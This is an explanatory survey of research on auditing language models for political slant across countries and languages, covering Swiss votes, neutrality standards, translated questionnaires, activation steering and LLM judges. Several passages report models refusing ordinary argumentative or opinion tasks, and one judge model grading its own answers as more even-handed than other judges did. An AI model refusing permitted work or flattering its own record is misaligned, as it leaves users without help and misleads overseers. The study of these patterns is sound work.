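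Comparing averages can also hide differences between a model and the public. If half of Brazilians favour a policy and half oppose it, the public's average is 0.5. A model that answers "it depends" all 50 times also averages 0.5, so its measured distance from the public is zero, even though no Brazilian gave that answer. Comparing the full spread of answers would avoid this problem. A model's average across issues can similarly hide strong positions on individual ones. In the United States, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models combine strongly partisan positions on single issues, such as liberal views on healthcare with conservative ones on policing.

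The method works in any country with a recent, representative survey, but a recent one is hard to get. Even in this study, the models were tested nearly three years after the public was surveyed.

### Popular votes: Switzerland

For *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (June 2026), the independent researcher Joel Barmettler tested models on opinion questions, like those in surveys and questionnaires, and on actual proposals put to Swiss voters. The Swiss vote on such proposals several times a year, and the parties publish recommendations on how to vote.

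Barmettler compared 66 models' answers to the Smartvote questionnaire with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models clustered to the left of the parliament's centre. Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and the Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

Barmettler then told nine leading models to answer yes or no on 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. The prompts used text from the official voters' booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, at three levels of detail: a short summary, the summary with background, and the full text with the arguments for and against. The main results use the short German summary and cover eight models, because Gemini refused to answer 98% of the time in that version.

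On these popular votes, most models agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte or the centre-right FDP. The models were 22 points closer to Die Mitte than to the Social Democrats, whereas on Smartvote they had been four points closer to the Social Democrats. A model's position on one test didn't predict its position on the other, although eight models are too few to be sure of that.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models support progressive principles but are more cautious about specific laws. Grok and Mistral fit this well. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected left-wing and right-wing proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties support change more often, so a model that mostly votes no will agree with them less, even if it isn't right-wing. But Smartvote's questions aren't very abstract; one proposes a national minimum wage of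 4,000 francs a month. They also came with arguments for and against, while the short summaries of the popular votes had none. The tests also differ in their topics and answer scales, so it's hard to say which difference caused the models' positions to shift.

Memory is another possible explanation. GPT-5.4 matched the result of 47 of the 48 votes, and most of the results were probably in its training data. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but for two of the models there were only eight such votes. Memory also seems able to explain the shift towards the centre, although Barmettler argues that it couldn't, because knowing the result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. A model that repeats the results will agree most with whichever party wins most often, and in Switzerland that is usually a party in the centre.

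The language of the question affected some models' answers much more than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes, and Mistral on 50%. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Extra information mattered less, and models gave the same answer at all three levels of information on 81–96% of the votes. It did affect refusals, and Gemini refused only 13% of the German questions once it had the full text.

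Even with perfect data, siding with the majority isn't the same as being neutral. In the closest of the 48 votes, the winning side got 50.4% of the vote, so a model that matched the result disagreed with almost half the voters.

### What counts as neutral

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no answer is completely neutral, partly because the idea of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Tijl De Bie, who worked on Buyl and colleagues' study, told PsyPost that people from different cultures would disagree about what "neutral" means on a given issue. An auditor still has to choose a standard, and there are four main candidates.

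A model can be compared with the national median, so that it counts as neutral if it answers like the middle of the country's public. This stops a foreign company from exporting its own country's politics, which Freitas and colleagues see as a matter of national sovereignty over information. It also commits the model to whatever the majority believes about an unpopular minority.

**Equal treatment.** A model is neutral if it serves all sides equally well, whatever the public thinks. Stray and colleagues measure this by looking for the answer that gets the highest approval from both sides of an issue while keeping the two approval rates as equal as possible. Among 7,434 Americans, GPT's ordinary answers scored 0.72 with the liberal side and 0.60 with the conservative side, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers with one paragraph for each side scored 0.69 and 0.68. The method doesn't need a left-right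 scale, so it should work in other countries, but so far they have tried it only in the United States.

Equal treatment doesn't settle which sides to include or how much weight to give each. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) adopts Wikipedia's rule that an article should present significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally", which gives a small party less space than a large one. The editorial standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) count even a refusal to argue a requested position as a failure of neutrality.

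**Expert consensus** suits questions with a factual answer. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of elite economists on 885 propositions. The models mostly leaned the same way as the panel, but did worse where the economists were divided. Those are often questions that political parties fight over, so an auditor lacks an expert consensus where one is most needed.

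**An international norm.** Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should support them without presenting another side. GPT-4o gave a direct answer 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 69% of the time, which fails this standard but meets the standard of equal treatment. Freitas and colleagues object that supposedly universal values often reflect Western ones. A national constitution is a possible compromise. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tests models against the values in Germany's constitution.

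The difference between the standards is clearest outside the West, as two invented cases illustrate. In country A, 80% of the public and every party in parliament oppose same-sex marriage, and a model supports it. In country B, 85% of people tell pollsters they approve of the president, but the president's critics go to prison, and a model criticises the president for imprisoning them.

| Standard | Country A | Country B |
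|---|---|---|
| National median | Slanted | Slanted according to the polls, but the true median is unknown |
| Equal treatment | Slanted, unless it argues the opposing case equally well | Depends on whether banned opposition parties count as a side |
| Expert consensus | No verdict, because the dispute is about values | Depends on whether experts can speak freely |
| International norm | Unclear, because the Universal Declaration doesn't mention same-sex marriage | Not slanted, because the Declaration protects free expression |

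In country B, fear and censorship affect surveys differently. Frightened people hide their views, which researchers can partly correct for with a list experiment. They show people several statements and ask only how many they agree with, not which ones. A random half of the sample gets one extra statement, such as "I support the president". If the average count is 2.0 without it and 2.6 with it, about 60% support the president. The estimate is imprecise, but no respondent has to reveal a view on the president. Censorship is harder to correct for, because people who have never heard the case against the president may sincerely approve. The survey would then be accurate, and a model that matched it would reproduce the effect of censorship on public opinion.

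Equal treatment is probably the best default for comparing countries, since it doesn't require a model to hold the majority's opinions or Western ones. It isn't enough on its own, because in country A no party argues the other side. Auditors can at least report results against two or more standards, to show how much their findings depend on the standard chosen. Fisher and colleagues propose something similar for developers, a "political nutrition label" that lists a model's leanings separately for different countries and languages.

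### Auditing without a reference point

Many countries have no voting advice application, expert ratings or trusted survey. An auditor there can still measure user-mirroring, because this only requires comparing the model's answers with each other. The auditor can also measure some forms of slant this way, by attributing the same proposal first to one party and then to another and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* tested for this kind of bias and found that models were more negative towards right-wing conservative parties.

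If the parties have at least published manifestos, the auditor can give a model the text and check how the model presents it. *Polistemics* (2026) scores whether a model invents or omits positions, praises or criticises them, and softens a party's rhetoric. This doesn't require placing the parties on a left-right scale. But the test won't detect slant in what a model says without the manifesto, and users rarely supply one in an ordinary conversation.

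Models can also be compared with one another, as Buyl and colleagues did with 19 models. This will pick out a model that is unusually friendly to a government, but it will miss any slant that all the models share. *POW* (2025) maps the range of political views that a model will endorse, stay neutral on or refuse to support, rather than trying to find a single position. If a model will write in favour of the governing party but never for the opposition, an auditor can report that without first deciding where the political centre is.

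## Putting the same questionnaire to models in many languages

Most auditors who compare a large number of languages use the Political Compass, which exists in many official translations. Its arbitrary zero point matters less here because the auditor is comparing the same model's scores across languages. But the comparison only works if the test's 62 statements mean the same thing in every language and the model understands them equally well.

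### From questionnaire to score

The auditor gives the model each statement in the chosen language and tells it to pick one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If the model doesn't pick one, the auditor may ask again. Answers vary from one run to the next, so careful auditors ask several times and take the average or the most common answer.

Each answer then earns points. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, print the points for every statement. Disagreeing with "The rich are too highly taxed", for example, earns −5 on the economic scale, and agreeing earns 0. Eighteen statements count towards the economic score, 43 towards the social score, and one towards neither:

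economic score = total points ÷ 8 + 0.38

social score = total points ÷ 19.5 + 2.41

Both scales run from −10 (left or libertarian) to +10 (right or authoritarian). If a model disagrees in English that the rich are too highly taxed, but agrees in Spanish, that one answer puts its Spanish economic score 0.63 points further right.

### Differences between languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the official translations in 14 languages to seven open models. They tried 11 wordings of the instruction around each statement, such as "State your opinion on the following proposition", but left the statements unchanged. Larger models gave more left-wing and libertarian answers than smaller ones from the same family, and English answers were usually among the most left-libertarian. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and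 Persian followed this pattern less, and in some models they leaned towards the authoritarian right.

In the larger of two Aya models, 53 of the 91 possible pairs of languages differed significantly on the social scale, compared with 28 in the smaller one, even though the larger model's scores for most languages were close together. Whether a difference is significant depends on how much the answers vary across the 11 instructions, so a model that answers more consistently can show more significant differences even when the gaps are small.

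*Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) examined whether language affects models' scores more than nationality does. The researchers machine-translated the Political Compass test into the 33 official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries and gave it to 15 models. They also asked the questions in English with an assigned nationality, as in "As an Italian citizen, do you…". Scores lay on average 3.15 points from the model's mean position across languages, but only 1.24 points from it across nationalities. Changing the language while keeping the nationality fixed made a significant difference in 19 of 30 comparisons, and changing the nationality while keeping the language fixed did so in 11. Translation errors could explain some of the extra spread between languages, since the nationality test was only in English.

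*Bias Beyond Borders* (Nadeem, Seth and colleagues, 2026) reused this benchmark of 50 countries and 33 languages. Models wrote a short opinion on each statement, and a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scored the opinion from −10 for strong disagreement to +10 for strong agreement. The averages ranged from −2.49 in Portuguese to +2.62 in Zulu. The paper treats negative scores as left-wing or libertarian, which puts Persian, Polish and Turkish clearly on the left-libertarian side. Gurgurov and colleagues had found these three languages to be exceptions to the leftward trend. The two studies used different models and scoring, but the conflict is a good reason not to rely on either study's ranking of languages.

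In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. They adapted the questionnaire's statements to Pakistani politics and had three native speakers check each translation. GPT models moved from libertarian-left in English to authoritarian-left in the Pakistani languages. However, the English test used the original statements, so the adaptation may explain part of the change. The results for individual languages are also hard to interpret because the paper describes Sindhi answers as consistently libertarian-left in one passage and as shifting to the authoritarian right in another.

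The choice of language, even between English and Spanish, can reverse a conclusion about how a company's models have changed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who work in Buenos Aires, gave three generations of OpenAI models the official tests in both languages.

| Model | Economic score in English | Economic score in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 |

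OpenAI's models appeared to move right between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o when tested in English, but left when tested in Spanish. Every model was still left of centre in both languages.

These averages combine a baseline condition with five in which the prompt gives the model an Argentine political identity, such as Peronist. On average, GPT-5.2 was 0.32 points further right in Spanish than in English, but in the baseline alone it was 0.38 points further left.

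In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which compared five models in English, Spanish and French and dropped the identities from the main test. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English, though some of those pairs had been nearly tied. The researchers then repeated the test with independent translations and with paraphrased statements. Scores still differed between languages, but the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the wording. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that a model's score depends on the language, but much less confident about which language produces the more left-leaning score.

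### Do political opinions carry over between languages?

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found far smaller differences. They used the 239 voting-advice statements described earlier, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They first checked whether rewording changed each model's answers, and kept only the six of 15 models that passed at least half of these checks. Overall, the six models' answers were about equally left-wing in all five languages. The answers differed on a few single issues, such as showing more support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

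A model could still give matching answers by coincidence, if it had learned separate political associations in each language that happen to agree. To test this, Weeber and colleagues retrained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on statements from English-language party manifestos. They used a form of preference training that shows the model a better and a worse answer to each question. In the left-wing version, the better answer agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones, and the right-wing version reversed this. The answers in all five languages moved by about the same amount, whereas only the English answers should have moved if the associations were separate. The main exception was the right-wing version of Llama, whose answers on the welfare state differed significantly between languages.

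This seems to contradict the Buenos Aires results, which cover three of the same languages. One possible reason is that Weeber and colleagues recorded only whether a model agreed or disagreed, while the Compass score also changes when an answer moves from "disagree" to "strongly disagree". They also removed the least steady models before comparing languages.

If opinions carry over between languages, English post-training could give a model the same slant in Latvian or Nepali, and correcting the slant in English could correct it there too. Weeber and colleagues can't confirm this, because they tested only languages with plenty of training text. They chose these five because the test statements come from European politics and might not suit other political systems, and because some of the models officially produce only these languages. They expect a model's opinions to differ even less from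 its English ones in a language with less training text, presumably because the model has little else to draw on.

Their expectation is hard to reconcile with Waight and colleagues' finding that models often describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with a controlled press. Both could be right if they apply to different questions. A model might carry over its answers on the minimum wage from English, but draw its description of Turkmenistan's president mainly from Turkmen text. Transfer may also be weaker where a model understands the language poorly. Testing the retrained models in Nepali or Latvian would help settle this, but Weeber and colleagues leave such languages to future work.

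### Errors that look like slant

Translation can make a statement stronger or weaker. One Compass statement reads "Good parents sometimes have to spank their children." Translating "spank" into German as *schlagen*, which can mean anything from slapping to beating, would make the statement harsher. A model might then accept the English version but reject the German one, which would move its social score 0.26 points in the libertarian direction.

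Levy Yeyati and colleagues' results for individual statements can help identify such cases. On the spanking statement, all five models tested scored more libertarian in Spanish than in English. The models came from three companies, so the wording is a likely cause, although similar training text could have the same effect. The statement about taxing the rich, by contrast, moved GPT-5.2's economic score 0.36 points to the right in Spanish, more than the model's whole average shift, but moved the other models' scores by at most 0.07. A bad translation would probably have affected the others too.

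Auditors can't always tell from a paper how good its translations are. *Bias Beyond Borders* describes the statements in Helwe and colleagues' benchmark as human-translated, but Helwe and colleagues say they used tools such as Google Translate.

Some concepts don't have a local equivalent even when the translation is accurate. The Compass asks whether charity is better than social security for helping the disadvantaged. In Pakistan the state collects *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, so charity and social security aren't clearly opposites. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem acknowledge that even their adapted test may not capture Islamic jurisprudence or tribal governance. In one example they give, a model used religious language in Urdu about a traditional principle of justice, and the scoring wrongly counted the answer as support for violence.

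A model may also tend to agree with whatever statement it is given, and the Compass assigns a political position even to a model that gives the same answer every time. The positions below follow from the published points.

| Answer to all 62 statements | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| Agree | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| Disagree | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.0 | −4.4 |

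The economic statements are balanced, but for 31 of the 43 social statements, agreeing is the authoritarian answer. A model that agrees more often in a language it handles badly will therefore look more authoritarian in that language. This could explain some of the authoritarian shift in the Pakistani languages.

The problem may be worse in *Bias Beyond Borders*, because the scoring it describes gives positive points for agreeing with any statement, whether left-wing or right-wing. The languages with clearly positive averages were Zulu, Xhosa, Tsonga, Northern Sotho, Amharic and Thai, most of which have little text online. A tendency to agree seems at least as likely to explain these averages as an authoritarian slant.

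Helwe and colleagues found the opposite problem in Thai, where every model answered "strongly disagree" to every statement. Those answers would place all of them at the economic centre of the Compass and well towards the libertarian end. The researchers suspect a translation error. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, where models answered in their own words, the Thai answers leaned towards agreement. That study tested different models, but its result suggests that the error may have been in the translated answer options rather than the statements.

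Refusals and other unusable answers also vary by language. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 8B's average for unusable answers was 0.5 in English, 27.0 in Spanish and 29.3 in Russian. The paper gives these figures as percentages in one place and as counts in another, so the Russian figure could mean 29% of the statements or almost half of them. If an auditor just adds up the points, a missing answer counts the same as "agree", which earns 0 on every statement. Helwe and colleagues asked up to five times for a valid answer and counted the test as failed if any statement still lacked one. The models completed the test in between 14 and 28 of the 33 languages, so the averages leave out the languages in which each model failed.

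**A model with weak skills in a language can look centrist.** If it picks its answers at random, its scores will average about zero on both scales. The models Helwe and colleagues tested averaged −3.1 on the economic scale and −3.2 on the social scale when answering in English with an assigned nationality. Across languages, without a nationality, they averaged −1.2 and −1.9. They may have given more moderate answers in other languages, or more random ones.

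The same doubt applies to the larger Llama model in Gurgurov and colleagues' study. It gave some of its most centrist answers in Turkish and Slovenian, which are not among the eight languages it officially supports. Weak language skills are a less convincing explanation for the smaller Aya model's results, because it officially supports Turkish but its Turkish answers were firmly in the authoritarian right.

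An auditor can check for both guessing and yes-saying by adding a reversed version of each statement. A model that understands the statements shouldn't agree with both "The rich are too highly taxed" and "The rich are taxed too little", and if it disagrees with the first, it should usually agree with the second. If a model often contradicts itself in Slovenian but rarely in English, the auditor shouldn't treat its Slovenian score as a political position.

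### Correcting slant inside the model

Researchers have also tried to change a model's political answers without retraining it, using a method called activation steering. A model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers calculate the average difference between the activations for two kinds of text, such as liberal and conservative, and then shift the activations in that direction while the model answers.

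Gurgurov and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts in English. They changed the quarter of the model's attention heads (components that relate words to one another) that best distinguished the two kinds of text:

new activation = old activation + strength × usual variation × direction

Steering the model along a direction calculated only from English texts moved its English answers left or right, as intended. It also moved the model's answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This fits Weeber and colleagues' finding that a model's political associations are largely shared between languages.

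But steering also caused more unusable answers, especially outside English. Steering the model in the liberal direction at medium strength raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 in Turkish, but only from 0 to 1.4 in English. A developer who checked only the English answers would miss most of this increase.

*Bias Beyond Borders* builds on an earlier steering study, *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), and aims to make the correction work more evenly across languages. Its method rotates each language's activations to line up with the English ones, then applies one shared correction, which is weaker when the model is uncertain. In tests on two small models, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek, the average score moved closer to zero in Zulu (from 2.62 to 0.90), Portuguese (from −2.49 to −0.78) and English (from −1.10 to −0.37).

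Every language's score shrank to between 31% and 44% of its original size. The correction may have worked equally well in every language, but vaguer answers could have produced the same pattern by making the classifier less confident. A model can also score near zero without being neutral. Half of the 18 economic statements favour the right and half favour the left, so if agreement always earns positive points, a model that always takes the right-wing side will average about zero on them.

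Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside auditors can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. Steering can also add slant as easily as remove it, and Gurgurov and colleagues warn that someone could use the technique to promote a political viewpoint without users knowing.

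## Scoring free-text answers in many languages

People usually ask a chatbot to explain an issue or write something, rather than to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Free-text tests are closer to this use, and they avoid the bias toward agreeing that distorts fixed questionnaires. But the auditor has to score thousands of passages, many in languages that nobody on the team reads. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tried two scoring methods, a statistical classifier and an LLM judge.

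### Measuring a model against its own arguments

The study covers 11 models from nine developers, 16 languages including English and Swahili, and 14 topics such as immigration, democracy and public transport. For each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic, the researchers asked for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, for a total of almost 74,000 passages. They assembled each prompt from one of five sentence frames, one of five aspects of the topic and one of five words for the stance. One English prompt reads "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies."

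The researchers scored the passages with embedding models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. In each cell, they fitted a classifier to tell the ten "for" passages from the ten "against" passages. The classifier then scored the ten neutral passages from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for), and the average of those scores is the cell's neutral point. They did this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.

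This method compares the neutral text only with arguments that the same model wrote in the same language, so it needs no outside definition of left and right. An auditor could use it in a country with no voting advice application or expert ratings.

It also can't show whether the neutral text is slanted by any outside standard. Suppose a bilingual reader rated all of a model's passages on one scale from −10 (against) to +10 (for), and the neutral text scored +2 in both Greek and Thai. If the model's Greek arguments scored −8 and +8, the neutral text would be a quarter of the way from their midpoint to the "for" argument. If its Thai arguments scored −4 and +8, the neutral text would be exactly at their midpoint. The neutral points would differ only because the model argued the "against" side more weakly in Thai.

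The study's widest gap was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. The models' neutral text was closer to their own case for democracy in Arabic than in Japanese, but this doesn't show that the Arabic text praised democracy more.

### Where the variation comes from

Amayuelas and colleagues then split the variation in the scores by source.

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of the systematic part |
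|---|---|---|
| Different passages within a cell | 88.0% | |
| Language combined with topic | 6.4% | 54% |
| Language alone | 1.0% | 8% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Everything involving the model | 1.4% | 12% |

The two language terms make up 62% of the 12% that is systematic, about five times as much as all the terms involving the model combined. A user can therefore expect a bigger change after switching from English to Thai than after switching from ChatGPT to Grok.

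"Language alone" means a lean in the same direction on every topic, and that lean is very small. Most of the language effect varies by topic. On public transport, for instance, the neutral point was much higher in Chinese than in Portuguese for all 11 models, but on immigration it was higher in Portuguese.

The split between these two terms depends on which side the researchers called "for". On one topic, "for" meant supporting environmental policies, and on another it meant supporting national identity. A language with a steady conservative lean would score low on the first and high on the second, and the calculation would count that difference as language combined with topic. The published scores show little sign of a consistent political lean, though. Russian is above average on both gender policies and security measures, and Thai is below average on both gender policies and religion.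 Turkish comes closest to a consistent left lean, with high scores on environmental policies and low scores on security and religion, but it is also above average on defence.

Randomness in the model's choice of words explains little of the 88% of variation that falls within cells. When the researchers reran the neutral prompts for five models with that randomness turned off, the within-cell share fell only from 87.3% to 86.8%. The ten passages in a cell came from ten different prompts, and the researchers conclude that the wording of the request affects the answer. Some of the 88% is probably classifier error. The classifier put a "for" passage and an "against" passage from the same cell in the right order only about 79% of the time.

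Whatever its source, averaging over several wordings shrinks this noise:

systematic share = 12 ÷ (12 + 88 ÷ number of wordings)

With one wording, 12% of the variation between scores is systematic. With ten, the noise falls to a tenth and the systematic share rises to 58%; reaching 93% would take 100 wordings. Ten wordings are therefore too few to show where one model stands on one topic in one language, but they are enough for averages across all 11 models. When the researchers split each cell's passages into random halves, the averages for each language and topic correlated at 0.87 between the halves.

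### Is it the language or the translation?

The models' scores also vary across languages in largely similar ways. Amayuelas and colleagues left out one model at a time and used the average of the other ten to predict its scores for each language and topic. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.61, ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, and fell to about zero when they shuffled the language labels. They estimate that the original correlation would be about 0.9 without noise.

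One explanation is that all the models learned from much the same web text in each language. Another is that they all received the same translated prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 1,770 short phrases from English, once each. If its Thai word for "concerning" sounds slightly critical, all 11 models would shift together, and the shift would look like an effect of the Thai language.

The researchers checked the translations with software from other developers, which flagged 124 phrases on two kinds of test. Most were single words that set the stance, and Swahili had the most flagged phrases. Human reviewers had not finished checking them. The synonyms already in the prompts offer some reassurance, because swapping one stance word for another moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. To explain the whole language effect,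 a new translation would have to move the neutral point much more than a synonym does.

The choice of wordings could inflate the apparent effect of language too. The researchers drew ten of the 125 possible wordings separately for each language and topic, and gave the same ten to every model. If the ten for Thai happened to favour one side, that would look like an effect of Thai. The researchers estimate that wordings that push the models in the same direction explain at most 45% of the variation within cells. Averaged over ten wordings, this comes to at most 4 of the 7.4 percentage points attributed to language. The remaining 3.4 points would still be more than twice the 1.4 attributed to the models, so language probably matters more than the choice of model, though perhaps not five times as much.

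The pattern doesn't obviously follow public opinion. The researchers compared the neutral points with World Values Survey answers on 11 topics and found no significant correlation on any of them, but with only 16 languages, they could have missed a moderate one.

The scores also don't match human judgement closely for single passages. Three raters scored passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian on a five-point scale without seeing the classifier's results. The correlation between a rater and the classifier was between 0.31 and 0.37, compared with 0.64 between the two raters of the English passages. When scores were averaged by topic, the correlation with the classifier rose to between 0.51 in Greek and 0.77 in Russian. The classifier therefore orders topics within a language roughly as people do, but this comparison doesn't test whether it compares two languages correctly, which the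 main finding depends on. It also covers only European languages with plenty of text online.

### Even-handedness in 16 languages

The second test reused the "for" and "against" passages. Following a procedure developed by Anthropic, Amayuelas and colleagues showed an LLM judge both requests and both answers, and asked whether the model had helped one side more. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs asymmetric. Asymmetry was most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs passed. More than 82% passed on each of the other 11 topics.

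When the judge found an imbalance, the "for" side had got more help over 11 times as often as the "against" side. In some pairs, the model listed the arguments against a position as requested, then rebutted each one. Models also refused to argue against a position almost three times as often as they refused to argue for one.

On the three worst topics, the left usually takes the "for" side, so this looks like the familiar left slant. Whether it is a fault depends on the standard used. Some of the requests were for an editorial opposing gender equality policies. A model that is reluctant to write one fails the test of equal treatment, but a developer who follows an international human rights norm might want that reluctance.

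The overall rate also depends heavily on the judge. On 2,419 pairs that three judges all graded, Gemini passed 85.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini passed 97.2%, so Gemini failed five times as many. But the judges agreed on which topics were worst and which side got more help. The third judge, Cohere's Command A, appeared to apply the refusal scale backwards, and it rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other judges rated them.

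The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements between Gemini and GPT by hand and sided with Gemini in 11. GPT tended to pass any pair in which both answers contained substantial text, even if one had changed the subject. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a similar problem with GPT-5, which sometimes passed a pair when one answer sounded helpful but didn't engage with the request. But twelve cases is a very small sample, and nobody has compared the judges' grades with those of independent human raters.

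### Can a language model grade answers in Yoruba or Nepali?

A model judging answers needs to understand the language at least well enough to notice when an answer is grudging. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges' verdicts stay the same across languages by asking five models to grade the same correct answers in up to 25 languages. Since only the language changed, the verdicts should have been identical. Their agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower in low-resource languages. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was a model built for multilingual use.

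The 0.3 figure makes the judges look worse than they are. On one task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. A judge that accepted 98% of answers at random would give matching verdicts in two languages about 96% of the time, which leaves little agreement beyond chance for kappa to measure. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) note the same distortion in their data in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*. But a judge can also give the same wrong verdict in every language, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out.

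Mehrabi and colleagues collected more than a million scores from four openly available AI judges in 27 languages, most of them African. They found that the same change in instructions can help one judge and harm another. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma's scores (Google) by an average of 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya's (Cohere) by an average of 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 in Yoruba. An audit that used Aya could therefore make a model look far worse in Yoruba just by translating the grading instructions.

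The judges also disagreed about which style of instruction produced the highest scores. When they graded translations, the correlation between their rankings was 0.46 for English, French, German and Spanish but 0.04 for the 18 languages with the least text. A shortage of text can't fully explain the low correlation, because it was also close to zero for Catalan, Persian and Arabic.

No single correction fixes these errors, because their direction varies. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers that used LLM judges outside English, cites work in which GPT-4 scored too generously, especially in languages with less text or a non-Latin script. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found that in ten African languages, GPT-5.2 mostly gave language-teaching answers lower scores than native speakers did, with some of the larger gaps in Yoruba and Zulu.

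It is safer to ask a judge simple questions than subtle ones. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges decided whether a model had complied with a request or refused it, and matched human labels more than 85% of the time in most languages, though less often in Igbo. Tone is harder to judge. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge compared English and Swahili answers and agreed with a native speaker 95% of the time, but one of its mistakes was to treat "they're still learning" as equivalent to a Swahili phrase meaning "it is just childishness". A judge like this one could miss the slant in an answer that describes one party's voters as inexperienced and another's as childish.

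*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026) reports that an LLM judge ranked six models consistently across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian on grammar and fluency, but that its coherence rankings had almost nothing in common between languages. The paper's average scores don't support the coherence result, since they put the six models in nearly the same order in all three languages. Its suggestion to have experts score about 100 samples in each language before relying on a judge is still sensible.

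Eight of the 33 papers in the survey reported no comparison of their scores with human or other reference labels, and one of the eight used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text. Other researchers checked their judge only in English, where it was most likely to work.

An auditor could instead translate the answers into English and grade those. *M-GATE* similarly measures translation quality by having models translate English sentences into another language and back, so its judges compare only English texts. For political answers, translation could remove the tone the auditor wants to measure. In Mehrabi and colleagues' tests, translating first gave the weakest match with human ratings, but many of those ratings were of translation quality, which a further translation would obscure. None of these studies tested judges on political slant in low-resource languages, so an auditor has to infer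 the judges' reliability from other tasks.

### The developers' own tests

Amayuelas and colleagues borrowed the procedure Anthropic uses on its own models. It uses pairs of prompts that cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, from persuasive essays to jokes. One pair asks about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each pair for even-handedness and also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views. In November 2025 the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

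Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both graded, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

OpenAI instead writes five versions of a question on each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Amplifying the user's view is a form of user-mirroring, so the test covers both slant and mirroring. OpenAI found little bias in answers to neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to charged ones. Strongly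 worded liberal questions had the largest effect.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political answers could show signs of bias.

Both tests centre on American politics, and OpenAI's detailed evaluation covers only answers in American English, without web search. Anthropic added tests in several low-resource languages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, but it describes them as measuring the gap in accuracy between those languages and English, so they don't measure political slant.

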